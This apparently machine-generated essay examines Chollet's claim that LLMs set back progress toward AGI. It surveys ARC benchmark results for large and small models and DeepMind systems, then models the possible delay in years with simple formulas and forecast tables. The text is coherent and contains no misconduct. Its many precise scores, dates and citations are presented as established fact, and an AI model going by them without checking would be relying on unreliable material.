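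Memory mattered a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC Prize's official test, which discarded its reasoning after each move. OpenAI got 38.3 per cent by keeping the reasoning and summarising older material when it grew too long (The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). That is nearly a fivefold gain, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a threefold one, so the two figures probably don't come from identical tests. OpenAI used the same model, so a better language model can't explain the gain.

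OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7 per cent on ARC Prize's Standard harness, a shared set-up for comparing companies fairly, and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own way of managing memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

Astra did much of what Chollet had said LLMs could not do. On OpenAI's set-up, it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. Astra also invented a compact notation for each game to record the rules and plan its moves. In a separate experiment that let it run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze full of guards, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols.

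Both sides can cite this result. Astra solved the games by building models of them and searching for plans, which is roughly what Chollet and LeCun think intelligence requires. But an LLM built those models and wrote the search programs itself. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a system that had the same later training without first learning from text, so nobody outside the company can tell how much Astra's success depended on language.

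Small teams seem to have moved in the same direction. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2025 preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 with a small network that learned which moves changed the screen. The network contained no language model and scored about 13 per cent, higher than the frontier LLMs of the time. The company also won ARC Prize's first milestone prize in 2026, this time with a small open LLM that plays by writing and running Python.

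### Small networks without language

The best evidence that the grid puzzles don't require a language model comes from neural networks that have never learned from text. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 adjustable values. For each puzzle, it starts with random values and adjusts them to find a short description of the examples. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, in about 20 minutes each on a single gaming graphics card.

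Sapient, a company in Singapore, attracted far more attention in June 2025 with its Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). The model has 27 million parameters and two linked parts, a slow one meant for planning and a fast one meant for detail. Sapient trained it on 960 puzzles, each with up to 1,000 copies in which the colours or orientation had changed. The training puzzles included the worked examples from the 400 puzzles in the test, but not the test answers. Sapient claimed a score of 41 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

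ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports lower scores on hidden puzzles, 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. A researcher at Ndea, Chollet's laboratory, led the analysis and found that an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points of the HRM, so the brain-like design made little difference. Having the network repeatedly refine its own answer made much more difference. One round of refinement during training added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

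When he trained the network only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, leaving out the other 560, it still scored 31 per cent, about three quarters of the original result. The HRM therefore works mainly by learning the particular puzzles it is about to solve, much as Cole's model did through test-time training.

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single network with 7 million adjustable values. The TRM keeps a draft answer and working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. After training on much the same kind of data as the HRM, it scored 44.6 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

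Jolicoeur-Martineau compared this with 37.0 and 4.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model thousands of times larger. xAI's Grok 4 scored higher than both, at 66.7 and 16.0 per cent. The comparison probably overstates the TRM's relative performance a little, because the leaderboard scores for LLMs come from hidden puzzles, and the HRM scored nine points lower on those.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) later examined where the TRM's score comes from, using a public version that solved 40 per cent of the puzzles. That version answers 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and chooses the most common answer. With a single attempt at the original, it solved 29.25 per cent. Its repeated revisions added little during testing, since it had already reached 38.25 per cent after the first step.

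The TRM's score fell to zero when Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced each puzzle's identification number with a blank or random one. The network isn't given the worked examples when it answers. It learned them during training, linked to the number, so removing the number is like giving a person the test grid without the examples. The TRM therefore can't attempt a new puzzle until someone trains it on that puzzle's examples.

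Newer small networks do somewhat better. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reports scores of 50.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 for a simpler version of the TRM. It also cites the Universal Reasoning Model, which has twice as many layers, trained for twice as long, and scored 53.8 and 16.0 per cent. These scores are well below those of the best LLMs, and each network can solve only the kind of puzzle it was trained on.

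The small networks also rely partly on methods from language research. The TRM uses attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, along with several later refinements that researchers developed for language models. Its success shows that a system can learn these puzzles without training on text, but not that anyone would have designed the same network without research on language.

### Two systems outside ARC

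DeepMind's AlphaZero is a much more powerful example of learning without text. Its network takes a board position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win. A search uses those estimates to look ahead and choose a better move. AlphaZero plays against itself this way, then trains the network to predict the moves the search chose and the eventual winner, which improves later searches.

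AlphaZero started from random play and surpassed the best chess programs within hours, but it played about 44 million games to do so, on thousands of specialised chips. A person learns an ARC-AGI-3 game in minutes, and most real problems lack the exact rules that let AlphaZero practise so much. AlphaZero shows that superhuman skill in such games doesn't require human text, but it doesn't show that AGI can be built without it.

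But DeepMind has applied both a descendant of AlphaZero and a system based on LLMs to the same problem, multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers. The method students learn takes 64 multiplications, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. In 2022 AlphaTensor, the descendant of AlphaZero, treated the problem as a game and found a method that takes 47, but it works only in a special arithmetic where one plus one equals zero. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, which uses LLMs, found a method that takes 48 and works for ordinary numbers, including complex ones.

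AlphaEvolve needs a person to supply a starting program and an automatic test that gives any program a score. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It selects some of the best programs found so far and shows them to a Gemini model.
2. Gemini suggests changes to the code.
3. The test runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The system stores the results, keeping some variety as well as the highest scores.

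For the multiplication problem, Gemini improved a program that searches for multiplication methods by gradually adjusting numbers, and that program found the final method. The LLM suggested sensible changes to the code, and the test caught its mistakes.

DeepMind's 2025 report on AlphaEvolve compared the full system with weaker versions. Results got worse when Gemini always had to start from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, and when DeepMind used only a smaller LLM. So both the evolutionary loop and the quality of the language model mattered. But DeepMind didn't report a version in which random or hand-written changes replaced the LLM's suggestions, as in the genetic programming that researchers had used for decades. The comparison with AlphaTensor doesn't show whether an LLM was necessary either, because each system did better in a different kind of arithmetic.

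AlphaGeometry, another DeepMind system, offers a more direct test. It combines a program that makes logical deductions with a neural network that suggests extra points and lines to draw. Trieu Trinh and colleagues reported in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024) that the deduction program alone solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems. It solved 15 with suggestions from GPT-4 and 18 with suggestions from hand-written rules.

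AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems by combining a deduction program with a neural network that Trinh and colleagues had trained on 100 million artificial examples. The network was designed like a language model but was trained on no human text. In this narrow field, a specialised network was far more useful than a general LLM. Other researchers later solved 21 of the 30 problems without any neural network, by combining the deduction program with an older algebraic method.

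### Useful or necessary

The table compares the ARC results by what each system used. Some scores come from public puzzles and others from hidden ones, so small differences mean little.

| What the system used | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| A language model answering directly | 0% (GPT-3) to about 10% (GPT-4.5) | 0% (GPT-4.5) |
| Search or training without a language model | 20% (2020 winner) to 54% (Universal Reasoning Model) | 2% (HRM) to 16% (Universal Reasoning Model) |
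| A language model with search or further training | 35% (Cole) to over 90% (GPT-5.6) | 1–2% (o3) to over 90% (GPT-5.6) |

Language models were clearly useful. The highest scores all come from systems that had one, and people could quickly add search or further training to an existing model. Greenblatt, for example, published his method within a week of the ARC Prize's launch. Given the state of the field in 2024, building on LLMs may well have been the fastest way to make progress.

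That doesn't make them necessary, because the systems in the table had very different budgets. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the TRM for about three days on four H100 chips, which would cost less than $600 at $2 an hour for each chip. One run of Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 test, at the setting that scored 62.7 per cent, cost about $26,000, not counting what OpenAI had spent creating the model. Nobody has given a system without language anything like the resources behind Astra, so the failure of such systems to match Astra is weak evidence about what they could have achieved with similar resources.

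More money might not have helped the small networks much. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that adding layers made the TRM worse at Sudoku, apparently because it memorised its few training puzzles. The larger Universal Reasoning Model did better on ARC, but an ambitious rival to LLMs would also need a substitute for the internet's text, such as video or simulated worlds. A fair test would give such a system the same computing power and later training as a leading LLM, and no laboratory has published such a test.

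Chollet replies instead that the gains came from adding what he had said was missing. He told an audience in 2025 that ARC scores rose substantially only after the field moved, in 2024, from making models larger to letting them adapt while they work on a problem (The Decoder). The evidence mostly supports him. Cole's model rose from almost zero to 35 per cent when it trained on each puzzle, and GPT-4o did several times better when a search checked its programs, while the much larger GPT-4.5 stayed near 10 per cent.

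But this reply is about what LLMs lacked, and doesn't show that the field could have done without them. It also leaves out how easily researchers added the missing part to LLMs. Chollet warned in June 2024 that adding it was "not a straightforward thing", but OpenAI showed o3's results six months later, apparently after at least a year of work.

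## How many years of delay the claim can support

Any delay depends on what researchers would otherwise have done, as well as on how easily they added what LLMs lacked. Its length is the time between when AGI would have arrived in some other history, the baseline, and when it actually arrives. Chollet never said which baseline he meant, and his remarks fit at least three.

### Three baselines

In one baseline, the LLM boom never happens and AI research keeps roughly its old level of funding. Chollet's comparison with 2015 and 2016, when far fewer people worked on AI, suggests this baseline. Defenders of LLMs also assume it when they argue that the boom enlarged the field. It is the most plausible of the three baselines because many investors came to AI for a product they could sell.

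It would not have given Chollet's favoured approach much support, though. He told Patel that the first contest on his puzzles, in 2020, had offered only about $20,000. He also said that researchers take up a benchmark once existing techniques make some progress on it, and that his was too hard for that. He had released the puzzles before LLMs became popular, so OpenAI did not cause all of the neglect.

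In a more ambitious baseline, the boom's money still arrives but goes to alternatives such as program synthesis and world models. Chollet seemed to have this in mind when he complained that the new resources were going to LLMs "instead of everything else they could be going to", and Afifi-Sabet understood him the same way. This baseline is the least plausible as history, because ChatGPT's success attracted much of the money. It makes more sense as a standard for how well companies could have spent it.

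In the remaining baseline, the same boom brings as much money to LLMs, but the laboratories keep publishing. Knoop assumes something like this in the argument about researchers building on one another's results. Continued publication is plausible for a year or two, but competition would have made it hard to sustain.

At least one frontier laboratory thinks publication would speed up its rivals. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown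 Calls* (2026) that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and that a roadmap for going faster would make the risks of AI worse. This supports Chollet's view that secrecy slows other developers, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of the delay in years.

### How much time four years can cost

Suppose the work needed for AGI runs at a fraction *r* of its baseline speed for *t* years. It makes as much progress as it would have made in *rt* years at baseline speed, so the delay is (1 − *r*)*t*. For example, work that runs at half speed for four years ends up two years behind.

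Chollet made his claim about 18 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and about four years after OpenAI described GPT-3. The table shows how much delay a slowdown over each period could have caused, and how long the slowdown would have to last to cause the delays he claimed.

| Speed of the needed work | Delay since ChatGPT (1.5 years) | Delay since GPT-3 (4 years) | Time to lose 5 years | Time to lose 10 years |
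|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop (*r* = 0) | 1.5 years | 4 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Quarter speed (*r* = 0.25) | 1.1 years | 3 years | 6.7 years | 13.3 years |
| Half speed (*r* = 0.5) | 0.75 years | 2 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Four-fifths speed (*r* = 0.8) | 0.3 years | 0.8 years | 25 years | 50 years |

Chollet said in June 2024 that OpenAI had already "set back" progress towards AGI. The delay by then could not have been five years, even if everyone had stopped doing the needed work when OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020. Some people were still doing that work, including Jack Cole, who was getting some of the best results on the puzzles with test-time training. For the delay to reach five years, the slowdown would have to continue well after June 2024. If progress had run at half speed since 2020, the slowdown would have to last until 2030.

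In *Thoughts on Francois Chollet's belief that LLMs are far away*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader wrote that Chollet had not claimed the missing ability would hold LLMs back for long. Another replied that he must have, or his estimate of a five to ten year delay would make no sense. The arithmetic supports the reply. If the missing ability needs only two more years of work at full speed, it would take four years at half speed, a delay of only two years.

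Knoop told Patel that the puzzles would probably take years to solve. But the neglect may have eased sooner than he and Chollet expected. The Decoder reports that Chollet later thought the field had turned in 2024 to models that adapt to new problems. If the needed work ran at half speed from GPT-3 until OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the delay was a little over two years. Chollet could answer that adaptation is only part of what AGI needs and that researchers still neglect program synthesis.

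Chollet's figure is easier to defend if the alternatives to large language models would otherwise have received the boom's money. Suppose the money would have made work on them five times as fast, but the work actually continued at its old speed. In the 18 months after ChatGPT, the alternatives would have advanced as far as they would in 7.5 years at the old speed, but they advanced only 1.5 years' worth. The difference is six years, which is within Chollet's range.

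That reading makes "set back" mean a missed opportunity, because the alternatives lost nothing they had before. It also requires the money to speed up research very quickly. If speed rises with the square root of the number of researchers, going five times as fast takes 25 times as many people, and in the example they all start work immediately. If the money arrived later, the alternatives could do the missing six years of work in about 14 months at that speed.

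Secrecy alone would take much longer to cause a five-year delay. Celera's restrictions reduced work on the affected genes by 20 to 30 per cent. If secrecy slowed the whole field by that much, it would have caused a delay of three to five months between the GPT-4 report and Chollet's interview, and a five-year delay would take 17 to 25 years. DeepSeek matched o1 in 130 days, so a five-year delay would require 14 waits of that length, one after another.

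### Working backwards from an arrival date

OpenAI could not have delayed AGI before it did anything to slow the field. Any delay it caused therefore cannot be longer than the time between its first such action and AGI's arrival. The sooner AGI arrives, the shorter the maximum delay.

In March 2026 Chollet said AGI could arrive as early as 2030. If the delay were ten years, the upper end of his range, AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2020, before the boom began. That was the year OpenAI described GPT-3, and more than two years before it released ChatGPT. A five-year delay would put the arrival in 2025, which is at least possible. But to lose those five years, the needed work would have to run at about half its baseline speed from GPT-3 until 2030, or at about 30 per cent of it from ChatGPT until 2030.

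This comparison is a little unfair, since 2030 was an early date and Chollet may not have held the same view in 2024 as in 2026. He had once expected AGI to take about ten years, then shortened his estimate to about five. If he still held the longer estimate when he spoke to Patel, he expected AGI around 2034, and his claim implied that it would have arrived between 2024 and 2029 without OpenAI. The later dates in that range are easier to believe, but the earliest would still mean that researchers would have built AGI by the year of the interview.

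Other forecasts give very different baselines:

| Forecast | Arrival | Baseline with a 5-year delay | Baseline with a 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, September 2026 | About 2026 | 2021 | 2016 |
| AI Futures Project, for an "intelligence explosion" | 2027 | 2022 | 2017 |
| Chollet, March 2026 | As early as 2030 | 2025 | 2020 |
| Demis Hassabis, a few months after Davos | 2029–2031 | 2024–2026 | 2019–2021 |
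| Demis Hassabis at Davos, January 2026 | 2031–2036 | 2026–2031 | 2021–2026 |

Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI was created. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers dispute this. If he is right, a ten-year delay would mean that AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2016, before Google published the transformer. AGI would also have arrived in an LLM, which would be surprising if LLMs were an off-ramp, as Chollet called them.

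The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts something slightly different, a period when AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Shapira notes in *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027* that the group recently moved its forecast back to 2027.

Marcus does not expect AGI this decade, so he could accept that LLMs caused a long delay without implying that AGI would otherwise have arrived before the LLM boom. But a late arrival would not itself be evidence that LLMs caused a delay. If AGI needs several difficult discoveries, it might arrive late with or without LLMs.

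### How the boom could speed up other research

If *r* is greater than 1, the formula gives a negative delay, meaning AGI arrives sooner than in the baseline. This could happen if the boom brought more people to alternatives as well as to LLMs.

At the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied, the number of papers without a language-model keyword grew 1.9-fold between 2022 and 2025. Doubling effort seldom doubles progress. If the speed of progress rises with the square root of effort (four times the effort doubles the speed), and effort would have stayed constant in the baseline, then *r* is √1.9, or about 1.4.

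At that speed, four years of research would gain about a year and a half. But the growth was gradual, and if it was steady over the three years, the gain by 2025 was about six months.

The square root is an assumption, so the table includes other ways of converting effort into speed. It also includes cases where effort grew less or fell, since papers on other topics may be a poor measure of work on routes to AGI.

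| Effort compared with the baseline | *r* if speed rises with the fourth root | *r* if speed rises with the square root | *r* if speed rises in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 times | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 times | 1.17 | 1.38 | 1.90 |

The choice of column changes the size of the effect but not its direction. In every column, *r* is above 1 if effort rose above the baseline and below 1 if effort fell below it.

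Much of the 1.9-fold growth may not count. Removing papers on diffusion models reduces it to about 1.7-fold and *r* to 1.3. More importantly, AI research was already growing quickly before ChatGPT and would probably have kept growing without it. If other work would have grown by 24 per cent a year without the boom, it would still have reached 1.9 times its 2022 level by 2025, so the boom added nothing and *r* is 1. If it would have grown faster, the boom slowed it down.

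Chollet's deeper objection is that papers do not measure new ideas. The square-root rule implies that a thousand times as many people should make about 32 times as much progress, but he thinks progress slowed.

Suppose 10 per cent of the 8,400 other papers in 2022 explored a really new direction, but only 4 per cent of the 16,080 in 2025 did. The number of such papers would have fallen from 840 to about 640, even though the total nearly doubled. By the square-root rule, *r* would be about 0.87, which amounts to a six-month delay over four years.

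Nobody has counted how many different ideas researchers were exploring, and doing so would be difficult. For example, a reader in 2017 could easily have classified the transformer paper as work on machine translation. Without such a count, the growth in the number of papers does not show that researchers were exploring more ideas.

LLMs could also raise *r* by helping researchers work faster. METR's investigation is better evidence of this than Brockman's loose estimate of the tasks his models could do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Shapira's notes put AI's share at roughly 80 per cent.

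The result does not mean that *r* is 2 for program synthesis. It concerns Anthropic's work on LLMs, and part of it relies on an index of benchmark scores, which Chollet would call a measure of skill. A small group working on an alternative also has far less computing power to test the ideas that AI helps it develop. McCandlish said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

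Still, if the alternatives benefit even half as much as Anthropic has, the acceleration could matter more than any earlier diversion.

### Delay, no effect or acceleration

LLMs may also have supplied a component that AGI needs and that would otherwise have taken years to build. If this saves *s* years, the net delay is (1 − *r*)*t* − *s*.

How much time the work on that component saves depends on whether researchers can build the parts of AGI at the same time. Suppose AGI needs a large memory that takes ten years to build and a reasoning system that takes 15. If separate teams work on both from the start, finishing the memory five years early saves no time, because the reasoning system still takes 15 years. Chollet thinks reasoning is the hard part, so he can accept that LLMs are useful and still set *s* close to zero. But if researchers need an LLM to develop the reasoning system, as Patel's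 argument about reinforcement learning suggests, having the LLM five years earlier could save all five years.

The numbers in the table below are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. The rows that start with ChatGPT's release cover seven years, roughly the time from then to 2030.

| Assumptions | *r* | *t* | *s* | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The needed work runs at half speed from 2020 to 2030 | 0.5 | 10 years | 0 | 5-year delay |
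| After ChatGPT, the alternatives get 1.9 times their old effort, but in the baseline the boom's money would have given them 20 times | 0.31 | 7 years | 0 | 4.8-year delay |
| The boom is the same, but secrecy slows the field by a tenth | 0.9 | 7 years | 0 | 0.7-year delay |
| The needed work runs at half speed for four years, but LLMs supply a component that saves two | 0.5 | 4 years | 2 years | None |
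| The needed work runs at half speed for five years, then at one and a half times its baseline speed for five | 0.5, then 1.5 | 5 + 5 years | 0 | None |
| After ChatGPT, the alternatives get 1.9 times the effort they would have had with the old funding | 1.4 | 7 years | 0 | 2.8-year acceleration |
| LLMs are themselves the route to AGI, and the boom doubles the speed of work on them | 2 | 4 years | 0 | 4-year acceleration |
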